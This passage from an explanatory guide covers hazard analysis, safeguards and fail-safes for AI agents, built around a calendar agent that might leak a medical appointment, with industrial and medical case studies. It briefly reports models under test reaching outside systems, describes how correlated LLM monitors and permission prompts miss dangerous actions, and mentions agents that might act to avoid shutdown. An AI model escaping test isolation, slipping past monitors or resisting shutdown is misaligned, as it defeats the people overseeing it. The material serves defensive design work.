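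The study also shows how hard it is to measure agreement between analysts. At first the tool compared the labels that different models gave to their findings, and it reported total disagreement whenever they used different names for the same controller. The researchers replaced this with a measure of shared words. After removing words like "to" and "the", it divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across the two. A score above 0.4 can count as a match.

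Suppose one model writes "agent emails private reason to Bob" and another writes "agent tells Bob private reason". They share four words out of six, which scores 0.67 and counts as a match. A third model's entry, "assistant discloses diagnosis to colleague", describes the same leak but scores 0 because it shares no words with the others. When Tetteh and colleagues instead used software that compares meanings, agreement on most kinds of entry was 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

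Comparisons made by people have the same problem. In the car study, the researcher who had used STPA matched the two lists, and his colleague then found one more shared hazard. Someone else might have matched them differently, which would change the counts for every method.

Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A person has to read every one, and a tired reviewer may approve an invented hazard or overlook a real one. For now, these models seem most useful for filling in the repetitive parts of a table, while people decide what belongs in the control structure and look for what is missing.

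### When everyone shares a wrong assumption

A good method and a careful team can still miss a hazard if everyone believes something false about the system. In 2014 an explosion destroyed a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene. The liquid reacted with the catalyst pellets inside, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control.

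The designers and operators believed that this reaction was impossible. Original tests had supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites. Leveson emphasises that the protective equipment worked as designed. A team that searched only for broken equipment would have had little reason to question the catalyst.

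AI developers have made a comparable mistake about their own tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' real systems. Testers may give a model a task that would be harmful in the outside world, relying on the test environment to be isolated. In these cases, the isolation was incomplete.

Each method gives a team some chance to question this assumption. In an FMEA, the team could list the barrier around the test as a part and ask how it might fail. In a HAZOP, it could ask where else the model's messages might go. In STPA, it could treat the tester as a controller who believes the test is isolated, and ask what feedback would show the belief is wrong.

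But a team that is sure about the isolation may leave the outside world off the diagram, and then it has no connection to apply a guide word to and no feedback to look for. A team could have followed every step of any of these methods and kept the same false belief, so the incidents don't show that the methods would have prevented them. The incidents also show that a test of an AI system is itself a system that can cause harm, so it needs its own hazard analysis.

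Leveson's remedy for such mistakes is to write down the assumptions behind an analysis and watch for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, Shell could have required new tests whenever the catalyst changed. An AI developer could have someone who didn't build the test environment check its isolation before testing begins and after any change to the model, its tools or the network. This takes little effort compared with a new hazard analysis, and it works whichever method the team used.

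### A trial that could settle the question

Sulaman and colleagues suggest a trial with two or more teams of three or four analysts, each team using one method. Experienced analysts would also build a thorough list of hazards as a benchmark. Sulaman and colleagues recommend including a system with more human involvement, where the methods may differ more than they did on the car. AI companies could run such a trial on products like the calendar agent, which a team can analyse in days instead of months.

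The organisers would need several AI systems with flaws that the teams don't know about. They could plant some, as Boston and colleagues did with errors in audit documents. But they can only plant flaws they can imagine, so the trial should also include systems that have already had incidents, using only documents dated before the incident. The organisers should choose those incidents without knowing which method the original developers had used, or they would repeat the problem with the fertiliser plant.

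They would then randomly assign teams to FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, with at least two teams for each method. One group should discuss what could go wrong without a set method, because a structured method is only worth using if it does better than open discussion. Another group could use a language model to draft the analysis. That group would need flaws that nobody had written about before the model's training, since a model trained on an accident report could repeat the answer without doing the analysis.

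People who don't know which team wrote which list should decide whether two entries describe the same hazard. They should record the share of the serious flaws each team found, the number of useless entries it listed and the hours it spent. They should also compare how much teams using the same method agree with each other and how much they agree with teams using other methods.

If two STPA teams agree no more with each other than with an FMEA team, the choice of people matters more than the choice of method, and a developer should pay for a second team before a new technique. If STPA teams repeatedly find serious flaws that teams using other methods miss, and the reverse rarely happens, Leveson's claim would have stronger support than a study of one fertiliser plant can give it. If each method keeps finding serious flaws that the others miss, as happened in the car study, developers of dangerous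 systems should use at least two methods.

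## From hazards to safeguards

After a team finds a hazard, by whatever method, it still has to decide what to change. If the calendar agent may tell Bob about the clinic, the team could remove a tool, rewrite some code, add a filter or put a warning in the user guide. These options differ greatly in how well they protect the user.

### The order of preference

ISO/IEC sets an order of priority for safeguards. Designers should start with an inherently safe design, which eliminates the hazard or reduces the risk by changing how the product itself works. If that isn't reasonably possible, or doesn't reduce the risk enough, they should add guards and protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last, and designers must not use them as a substitute for the other measures.

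The measures come in this order because they fail in different ways. Protection built into the design tends to keep working, but even good guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. For example, a warning label on drain cleaner doesn't protect a toddler who can't read.

For the calendar agent, the most drastic design change is to withhold `send_email`. The agent then can't leak anything by email, whatever the model outputs. But Bob will be left waiting at noon unless the user remembers to write to him, so the change reduces one risk and increases another. The agent could also still leak information through the work meeting's description.

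A narrower design change is to withhold the private data from the model. `list_events` could return only "busy" for every event except the meeting that has to move, and the notice that a new event exists could leave out its title, so the model would have no title to reveal. The agent would be worse at judging which of two events matters more, but here it asks the user before moving anything. The user might still mention the clinic in conversation, so this closes only the main route to disclosure.

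A filter that scans outgoing emails for medical details is a guard. Asking the user to approve each email has much the same weakness as a warning label. It resembles a guard because nothing is sent until the user clicks, but it protects the user only if they read the email carefully.

### Drawing a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram shows which safeguards stand between a hazard and a loss. Koessler and Schuett describe how a team draws one. The team writes an unwanted event in the middle of the page, lists its possible causes on the left and puts a preventive safeguard between each cause and the event. It then lists the consequences on the right and adds safeguards to limit each one. In more detailed versions, the team also notes what could defeat each safeguard and what routine work, such as tests and audits, keeps it effective.

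In an illustrative bow-tie for the calendar agent, the event in the middle is "the agent writes the medical reason in text addressed to Bob".

| Side | Cause or consequence | Safeguard | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The calendar gives the model the appointment's title | Return only "busy" | A later update restores titles |
| Left | The model thinks it polite to explain the change | Use a standard message with no room for a reason | The model adds the reason to the meeting's description |
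| Right | Bob reads the email | Hold each email for two minutes so that the user can cancel it | The user isn't looking |
| Right | Bob reads the meeting's description | Check descriptions and delete private details | Bob looks before the check runs |
| Right | The same leak happens to other users | Alert the developer after the first complaint | Nobody complains |

The choice of central event affects which safeguards the team will think of. If the central event in this diagram were "Bob learns about the appointment", the right side would be almost empty, because nobody can make Bob forget it. An earlier event leaves room there for safeguards that act before he reads anything.

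*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has a similar diagram for a self-driving car that meets an obstruction in the road. The last safeguard before a collision is automatic emergency braking, which becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier and doesn't work at all if the radar fails. The paper uses such diagrams to estimate risk while the car is driving. In 600 simulated runs, the estimates correlated strongly with collisions.

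Koessler and Schuett warn that a bow-tie oversimplifies because it shows each cause leading to the event along its own line and leaves out how causes and safeguards affect one another. They also note that it often only records what people already know. Like a safety case, it therefore needs to be based on a good hazard analysis.

### What developers put in their bow-ties

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them had worked on the risks of an agent that people outside the team use. In an interview of about an hour, each developer drew a bow-tie for one risk that their team had already tried to reduce. These were among the safeguards they described:

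| Safeguard | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, set responses or limits on output | 15 |
| Checks on the agent's work, often by another model | 14 |
| Backups, monitoring, code review and similar practices | 14 |
| Showing users the agent's sources, steps or explanations | 13 |
| Filtering the data that enters or leaves | 11 |
| Permissions for data and tools | 9 |
| Narrow tools, or actions that people can undo | 8 |
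| Human approval or revision of actions | 7 |
| Time limits | 3 |

The most common answer is close to ISO/IEC's first choice, since a fixed workflow removes some dangerous behaviour altogether, but it also removes some of the reason for having an agent. One developer had replaced a flexible agent with a predefined sequence of steps, and 12 said that reducing risk could make the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers make products less agentic to reduce the risks that companies created by making them more agentic.

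The developers also struggled to tell which safeguards they needed. Ten lacked ways to assess the risks, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Thirteen said that mature safeguards didn't exist yet. Seventeen worried that safeguards behaved inconsistently, often because they relied on language models too. Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work that safeguards required. A developer who had used a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution", and ISO/IEC would also rank it low.

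The counts show which safeguards developers chose, not how well they worked. The developers described their own work at a single company, and nobody tested it independently. They all had experience with the risks of agents, so less experienced teams may have weaker safeguards.

### From requirements to rules

"Include only essential details" is a reasonable instruction for a person, but ordinary software can't check whether an email obeys it. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each of the two requirements they derived from the user's and attendees' losses into a rule that software can check:

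- **Where data may flow.** Event details are private to people who aren't attending that event, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email must not contain data that is private to its recipient.
- **The order of tool calls.** After each call to `update_event`, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its title should be hidden from him. The software can work this out from the list of attendees, which is better than relying on the user to mark appointments as private.

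The two rules can conflict. Once the model has read the whole calendar, the private title may influence anything it writes. A strict system would treat every later email as derived from private data and block it, even though the second rule requires an email to Bob. The new meeting time also reveals that something came up at noon. Doshi and colleagues suggest several solutions, such as hiding unrelated events before the model writes the email, using an approved template, or asking the user.

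They sort the possible actions into four tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Require | Insists on the action | Every attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allow | Lets the action proceed without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user wants to include a private detail |

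The software that enforces these rules must be separate from the agent. It would intercept each tool call and check it before it runs, so the model couldn't ignore or evade a rule. A developer in the IBM study had instead written an agent's limits as instructions to the model, and said that "the constraints are not really constraints".

The software also needs to know which data are private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that allows a few optional hints about each tool. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory. A tool that can send data outside might be labelled "external write", and the software would stop private data from reaching it. If a label were "unsure", the software could ask the user.

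Someone still has to choose the right labels. The data-flow rule, like the requirement behind it, covers only emails, so data can still get out through the meeting's description. Labelling `update_event` as an external write would prevent this, but a developer who thinks of the calendar as the user's own might not label it that way.

### What a formal check proves

Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic, whose analysis tool searches for any sequence of steps that violates a given requirement. They described the tools, messages and labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching a tool that shouldn't have it. Without the design's rules, the search quickly found leaks. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants.

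The search covers every possible sequence of tool calls up to a set length. With three tools and a limit of five calls, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243, or 363, sequences. Testers who ran the real agent 363 times might see only a few of them, repeated many times. The search would miss a leak that takes six calls, but the leak to Bob takes only two, `list_events` and then `send_email`, so even a search with a low limit would find it.

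The result also applies to the description, not to a working product. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that intercepts tool calls, and a programming mistake in that software or a wrong label could let a leak through.

A formal check also can't show whether the rules are good. If a meeting's invitation list includes a violent former partner, an agent has to email that person the new details to obey the second rule and pass.

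Many developers instead use a second model to screen what the first one does. The second model can catch leaks of information that nobody labelled, such as a medical detail the user typed in conversation. This makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. Doshi and colleagues point out that the second model may fail to flag an appointment's title as sensitive, and that it may block harmless emails.

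A small chance of failure is a bigger problem when someone is trying to cause it. If a filter catches 99% of attacks and an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeated attempts don't make a rule in ordinary code more likely to fail, unless the code has a flaw to find.

### Layers and common causes

When no single safeguard is good enough, engineers add layers of protection. The layers help much less when one cause can weaken them all, as happened at the Bhopal plant.

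Suppose the calendar agent writes 1,000 emails that reveal private information, and two filters check each one. Each filter misses 10% of such emails when tested alone.

| | Independent filters | Filters with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the first filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those that the second also misses | 10% | 60% |
| Emails that reach someone | 10 | 60 |
| Overall miss rate | 1% | 6% |

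A common cause is a single fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. Here it could be a clinic's name that neither filter recognises. In the right-hand column, the second filter misses 60 of the first filter's 100 failures and only 40 of the other 900 emails. The pair is therefore six times as likely to let an email through as it would be if the filters failed independently. Testing each filter alone would not reveal this, because the second filter's overall miss rate is still 10%. The developer has to run both filters on the same emails and count the ones that get past both.

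Bow-tie calculations often hide this problem. Hartsell and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the safeguards fail, which they say assumes the safeguards share no way of failing. Their method can account for a shared condition such as heavy rain by adjusting the probabilities for the weather, but only if someone has included that condition in the model.

Rules in code can also fail from a common cause. If the calendar labels the medical appointment "public", the rule that blocks private data and the rule that asks the user will both let the title through. A standard message with no room for a reason would still protect the user, because it doesn't depend on the label.

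### One model checking another

Two language models are especially likely to share a weakness because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. If the model writing to Bob treats an explanation as good manners, a model checking the email may do the same.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This shows that the models' errors are correlated. It doesn't show that one model would miss 60% of another's errors, because the figure counts only questions that both got wrong.

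Buying the checker from another company gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate checker may still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes overall, but the developer shouldn't treat it as independent.

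Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. It calculates that the ten judges give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges with correlation r, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same result (10 / 2.89, or about 3.5). By that formula, even 1,000 such judges would give less information than five independent ones.

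A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made, and using the two types in sequence brought only small gains. The paper suggests several possible causes, including similar training and a tendency to read instructions too literally, but its data can't show which are responsible.

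These studies concern exam questions and grading, so the calendar agent's maker can't use them to determine how many leaks two models would both miss. The maker can find out by having people label a few hundred emails and running both models on them. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar step, using a small set of trusted examples to look for shared mistakes.

### Choosing from a long list

A thorough analysis of even a small agent can produce dozens of findings, and STPA doesn't rank them by likelihood. If a team adds a filter or a prompt for every finding, the agent may become slow and irritating, and the team may not know which safeguards matter.

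Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also give developers a catalogue of more than 100 strategies for reducing risk, drawn from nuclear safety, medicine, finance, military planning and other fields.

They start from the premise that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with a system built on a language model, so nobody can fully calculate its risk. Some safety strategies work without a complete list. For example, engineers build a lift to carry much more than its stated load, which protects passengers from overloads that nobody predicted.

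The strategies fall into five overlapping groups:

- **Structure:** design the system to withstand surprises, for example by putting a barrier between users and sensitive data.
- **Detection and response:** notice trouble early and contain it.
- **Formal methods:** search for risks step by step, as in HAZOP or a fault tree.
- **Adversaries:** make attacks harder, for example with decoys or unpredictable checks.
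- **Long-term planning:** release the system in stages and learn from each one.

Gutfraind and Bier narrow the choice by asking how much damage a failure could do, what resources the project has, and whether anyone is likely to attack it. An internal reporting tool that can't change any data may need only ordinary good design, such as access controls. The calendar agent changes data and writes to other people, so its maker should also consider monitoring and a hazard analysis.

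They report that these questions narrow the catalogue to a few dozen strategies, which is still a lot for a small team. In an earlier study, reviewers applied the catalogue to a system that sometimes gave false answers and rated 15% of the strategies as both highly promising and new to the project. This suggests the catalogue is good at prompting ideas, but the ratings don't measure how many errors the strategies would prevent.

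A team can learn more by comparing safeguards across findings. This illustration uses four findings about the calendar agent. The "fixed notice" is an email giving only the new time, which ordinary code sends to everyone on the attendee list after a change.

| Finding | User approves each email | Hide other events' titles | Fixed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gives Bob the medical reason | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
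| The meeting's description gives Bob the reason | No | Mostly | No |
| An email goes to the wrong person | Partly | No | Yes |
| The agent moves the meeting and nobody tells Bob | No | No | Yes |

Hiding titles and sending a fixed notice together address all four findings, and user approval adds little, so the team has those two safeguards to build first. Neither helps a user who doesn't want a former partner to hear about the change. To help that user, the team would have to rewrite the rule that every attendee gets an email so that users can exclude someone.

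A team that doesn't set its priorities deliberately may default to commercial ones. The IBM developers prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, user adoption, legal compliance or business goals. They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy, so a leak that embarrasses one user may rank low until a client complains.

### The cost of asking too often

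When a team can't decide whether an action is safe, it can easily leave the decision to the user by adding a permission prompt. Each prompt seems like a small burden, but people stop reading them when there are too many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Isolating the agent's tools was the safer alternative, but developers then had to configure each new capability.

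Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the company tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

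A classifier, a model that screens each command automatically, blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both safeguards would have stopped 943 (89.6%). The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

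Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also working on someone else's code, so they had less to lose than a programmer protecting a real project. Even so, a safeguard that catches one in seven dangerous commands is a poor last line of defence.

The same users rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also pay more attention to questions that come up less often and concern something they care about.

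Doshi and colleagues' "allow" and "confirm" tiers are meant to reduce the number of approval prompts. Suppose a user moves five meetings a week, each with four other attendees, and the agent emails every attendee. Approving each email would mean 20 prompts a week, or about 1,000 a year. If the agent asked only when an email would include something private to its recipient, and this happened once a month, the user would see 12 prompts a year. Doshi and colleagues haven't yet measured whether people read those prompts more carefully, but they plan to study notification fatigue when they test the system on real tools.

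## Choosing a fail-safe

Permission prompts and filters are meant to stop harmful actions before they happen. Some faults will get past them, so designers must also decide what the system should do after something goes wrong. A fail-safe brings the system to a safe state when a fault or dangerous condition arises. Switching software off can itself cause harm, even though it is the obvious choice.

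A hazard analysis has to supply four things before anyone can build a fail-safe:

- a safe state, in which the system can remain without causing the harm under study
- a trigger, which is the condition that starts the move to that state
- a way of getting there that doesn't depend on the faulty part
- a rule for restarting, including who may do it and what they must check

Instructing the calendar agent's model to stop if an email looks too revealing fails on the third point, because the same model that misjudged the email would also have to detect the mistake.

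Gutfraind and Bier suggest that software built on a language model could respond to an anomaly by going into "a safe state such as human intervention". That is a reasonable aim, but the person who needs to intervene may be asleep or in a meeting, so the designer still has to decide what the system does until somebody responds.

### Stopping, falling back and doing less

A system can stop completely, fall back to a simpler mode, or continue with some functions turned off. If the calendar agent stops, it makes no more tool calls. In a simpler mode, ordinary code could still send attendees the fixed notice. With some functions turned off, the agent could still read the calendar and point out conflicts, but it couldn't change events or send email.

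The choice of fail-safe depends on the hazard, as insulin pumps show. A pump gives a person with diabetes a steady background dose, called basal insulin, and extra doses when needed. Tandem's Control-IQ software adjusts the doses using a glucose sensor. Like the insulin system that Rismani and colleagues analysed, it can do this without a person approving each change.

*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* describes insulin pump software that predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead. The software reduces basal insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre and stops it below 70, since more insulin would push the glucose lower. But if the sensor's signal disappears for 20 minutes or longer, the pump goes back to the user's preset doses until the signal returns.

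Stopping would be dangerous in that second case because pumps supply only rapid-acting insulin, which soon wears off. According to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*, acids called ketones may develop within four to six hours of an interruption. They can lead to ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening.

The preset dose has its own risk. *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, an Austrian position paper, explains that this dose keeps insulin flowing but nothing then corrects for high or low glucose, so users should check their levels often. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* adds that a badly chosen preset can expose users to persistently high or low glucose. A user who has relied on automatic control for months may not know that the preset is out of date.

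In July 2025, Tandem warned customers about a fault that made some of its insulin pumps stop. The pump's software measures the electric current through its speaker and declares a malfunction if the reading falls outside a set range, according to a notice hosted by the medical supplier AdaptHealth (2025). Faulty wiring in some speakers triggered the malfunction. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Insulin Pump Correction* states that the malfunction stops insulin delivery and leaves the pump unusable. It lists 59 injuries and no deaths.

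A broken speaker doesn't prevent the pump from delivering insulin, but the shutdown does. The designers presumably reasoned that a pump shouldn't run if it can't sound an alarm. However, the speaker is also the part that would wake a sleeping user. If the pump stops at 11 p.m. and the user finds out at 7 a.m., eight hours have passed, and ketones may develop sooner than that. Tandem's planned software update adds persistent vibration alerts, and the company told users to turn on phone notifications and keep another way of taking insulin, all of which work without the speaker.

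### Where a car should stop

An automated car that loses a sensor on a motorway can brake to a halt in its lane, but the driver behind may hit it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer. If there isn't one, continuing slowly to the next exit may be safer than stopping, but the car needs enough working sensors, steering and power to reach the exit.

The United Nations adopted its first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable safety risk. The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, uses the term "mitigated risk condition". A proposal from May, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about a fallback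 to this condition. "Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal" and seems accurate, because other drivers can still run into a stationary car.

A car can also reach the required condition in a bad place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft, pointed out that manufacturers didn't have to report a car that reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe location, a term the draft didn't define. They also didn't have to report conflicts that occurred on the way there. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend might therefore never appear in the reports. Regulators revised the draft before adopting it, but the problem the comment identified applies to any fail-safe, because people may count a shutdown as successful without checking whether it made anyone safer.

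### When the agent halts halfway

Suppose the calendar agent is moving the work meeting from noon to three o'clock, and four colleagues, including Bob, will attend. It changes the event with `update_event` and then has to send four emails. The right response to a fault depends on how many of these steps the agent has completed.

| Where the agent halts | What the attendees expect | Response |
|---|---|---|
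| Before changing the event | All expect noon | Stop and tell the user |
| After changing the event, before any email | Most expect noon, but the calendar shows three | Send all four the fixed notice |
| After two emails | Two expect three, two expect noon | Send the other two the fixed notice |
| After all four emails | All expect three | Stop |

In the second row, the software could instead move the meeting back to noon, but that would work only if nobody had looked at the calendar in the meantime. After two emails, moving it back would mislead the people who had already rearranged their afternoon.

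The safe state here is for every attendee to have the same correct time, and switching off the agent doesn't guarantee that. Ordinary code could reach this state without the model if it saves the old time, the new time and the list of people to notify before it allows the change. If the model then hangs, the code can finish notifying the people on the list.

### The protection that closed the flare

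The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is a warning about fail-safes as well as false assumptions. After an unexpected reaction began filling the reactor with gas, an automatic protection system closed the gas's normal outlet.

The plant's second separation vessel separated gas from liquid and sent the gas to a flare to be burned. Liquid had to stay out of the flare, so the protection system closed the path whenever the liquid level in the vessel got too high. During the restart the level rose above its maximum and the system closed the path, as designed. According to Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, the gas could then no longer escape to the flare, and the pressure rose beyond what the relief devices could handle. The reactor burst, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast and burning catalyst pellets hit two people, and debris landed 800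 metres away.

Marsh (2023) reports in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* that the liquid level had returned to normal before this, but the operator didn't reset the system, so the path stayed closed. Flows and levels swung widely and alarms kept sounding, which operators had come to expect from earlier restarts. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they turned up the heat.

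Leveson explains that engineers had configured the control system for normal operation, so it neither reopened the path nor stopped the process when temperature and pressure became unsafe. The operators had manual trip switches but didn't use them. Managers seem to have relied on the operators to notice something strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training they needed.

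An open path to the flare might not have saved the reactor, because the reaction was fast and the relief system was too small for it. Marsh nevertheless lists the closed path among the critical factors. Safety required both keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it, and the system met the first requirement by violating the second. Leveson thinks this looks like a predictable design flaw and asks whether the original hazard analysis had identified it.

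A team can look for such conflicts by treating the fail-safe as another controller and checking its command against STPA's four types of unsafe control action. This illustration applies them to the Moerdijk protection and to a filter that blocks the calendar agent's revealing emails.

| Type | Closing the path to the flare | Blocking an email |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Liquid enters the flare | Bob reads about the clinic |
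| Given | Gas can't leave the reactor | Bob doesn't learn the new time |
| Badly timed | The path closes after liquid has entered | The block comes after the email has gone |
| Wrong duration | The path stays closed after the level falls | The filter also holds back later, harmless emails |

The "given" row contains the same mistake in both systems, since closing an outlet to keep one thing in also traps something that has to get out. This is easy to correct for the calendar agent. The software can block the model's email and send the fixed notice instead, which tells Bob the new time without revealing the diagnosis.

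### Starting again

At Moerdijk, nobody reopened the path in time, but at an Esso plant in 2017, operators overrode a protection too early. According to an account hosted by the research institute SINTEF, a short circuit caused a voltage dip and a fan failed, which opened automatic safety valves. The operators couldn't find out why the valves had opened, but they closed them 16 minutes after the short circuit. Pressure then rose in the waste gas system, and all six furnaces shut down.

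Automatic restart suits a fault whose cause the system can observe directly, such as a lost sensor signal that comes back. If nobody knows the cause, a person should find it before the system restarts. That person must also know that the system has stopped, so *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends a very clear indication of whether automatic control is working. The device should allow control to be stopped safely for at least 15 minutes, for instance to replace a sensor, and then restart by itself or prompt the patient to restart it.

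Restarting a system, like stopping it, can create a gap in protection. *Diabetes and technology*, a guide for doctors, recommends giving a patient another form of insulin within an hour of stopping a pump. It also recommends running the pump and an intravenous drip together for 60 minutes when a patient goes back from the drip to the pump.

For the calendar agent, the software should compare the calendar with its list of sent notices before it lets the model resume. Otherwise, the agent might move the meeting again or email everyone a second time. If the agent was halted after sending an email that revealed private information, the developer should also find out how that information reached the model, because the next email could contain it too.

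### Fail-safes for agents

Pan and colleagues recommend several mechanisms for agents, including rollback to an earlier state, handing decisions to a person, and kill switches. Their table matches these with kinds of failure but gives no success rates, and the IBM interviews didn't measure any. Designers therefore have to work out what each mechanism can do in their own system and then test it.

The simplest fail-safe is a time limit, where a timer outside the model halts the agent if a job takes too long. This stops a model that hangs or keeps retrying, but not an agent that sends Bob the diagnosis in three seconds. A badly placed limit can also cause the halfway problem, so if time runs out after `update_event`, the timer should trigger the fixed notices instead of just halting the agent.

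Reversible actions let people correct mistakes that no trigger caught. The software can restore a meeting's old time if it saved that time, but it can't make Bob forget an email he has read. Where possible, an agent should therefore start with the steps that people can undo and delay the others. Pan and colleagues want persistent agents, which carry information over between tasks, to record whether each stored item is recoverable and to include in that record the effects they have already had outside the system.

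Withdrawing an agent's permissions can stop it without its cooperation. The software that checks the calendar agent's tool calls could refuse `update_event` and `send_email` while still allowing `list_events`. Pan and colleagues advise restricting an agent's authority as if it were an untrusted account, with checks that the agent "cannot waive". The shutdown mechanism also needs to be outside the agent's control, in case the agent acts to avoid being shut down.

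Withdrawal works only if it covers every route the agent can use. The security tests in which agents reached real systems show why turning off the listed tools may not be enough for an agent that can write and run its own code. Pan and colleagues note that testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards in those tests, so we can't use them to estimate how often withdrawal would fail in normal use.

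Human takeover works only if someone can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Suppose the calendar agent sends 20 emails at one per second, and the user needs 60 seconds to see an alert and 30 more to understand it and press "stop". Without a delay, the last email goes out 70 seconds before the user can stop the agent. With a two-minute hold on each email, the user can stop the agent 30 seconds before the first one goes out, if the user is looking. Gutfraind and Bier similarly recommend detection and response for software if there is enough time to intervene.

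Anthropic's test of Claude Code's permission prompts showed that people often miss the danger even when they are looking. The test measured approval before an action. Taking over partway through an action is probably harder, because the user has to work out what the agent has already done. An alert should therefore list the completed steps, the pending steps and the people affected.

A physical emergency can overwhelm people too. *Explosion and fire at DSM, Beek. 7th November 1975*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a gas release at a Dutch plant. The first operator to reach the control room was in shock, and another left to investigate after giving orders about the fire alarm. HSE concludes that the way people raised the alarm was flawed. If a minute's delay could be disastrous, the system should go to its safe state before calling a person.

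### False alarms and missed ones

A more sensitive trigger catches more real faults but also halts the system more often when nothing is wrong. To decide how sensitive the trigger should be, a team has to compare the harm of an unnecessary stop with the harm of a missed fault. For example, if p is the chance that an email contains a leak, M is the harm of the leak and F is the harm of stopping the email, the software should stop the email when p × M is greater than F.

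Suppose a leak is 100 times as bad as sending a colleague a dull fixed notice in place of the agent's own email. The software should then block any email with more than a 1% chance of containing a leak. If blocking an email instead means that Bob never hears about the change, and the team considers that 25 times as bad as the dull notice, the threshold rises to 25%. The software would then have to let through many suspicious emails that it could block if the fallback were better. Improving the fallback may therefore protect users more than improving the detector.

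For the insulin pump, F is very large because an unnecessary stop can put someone in hospital, so a full shutdown is a poor response to a suspect speaker reading. The pump might do better to vibrate and keep delivering insulin while the user arranges a replacement. Control-IQ waits 20 minutes before it falls back, so a brief loss of signal does not change the dose.

False alarms also weaken the response to real ones. Moerdijk's operators had heard so many alarms during restarts that they assumed the last ones were routine too. A developer should therefore count unnecessary stops from the first trial and treat a high number as a safety fault, even if each stop does little harm.

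### Testing before relying on it

A test should create the fault and check whether the system reaches its safe state. Pressing the stop button while the agent is idle isn't enough. The calendar agent could halt at six points: before the change, after it, and after each of the four emails. The team could try four faults at each point: a model that hangs, a model that repeats its last action, an email service that is down, and a user who withdraws permission. That makes 24 tests, which a small team could run in a day with invented attendees. The email service test is especially useful because the fixed notice needs the same service. If that service is down, the software needs another way to tell the user, such as a phone notification.

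One of Marsh's lessons from Moerdijk is to design control systems to work during changes such as startup as well as in steady operation. For an agent, comparable changes include the first run after an update and a user adding a new tool.

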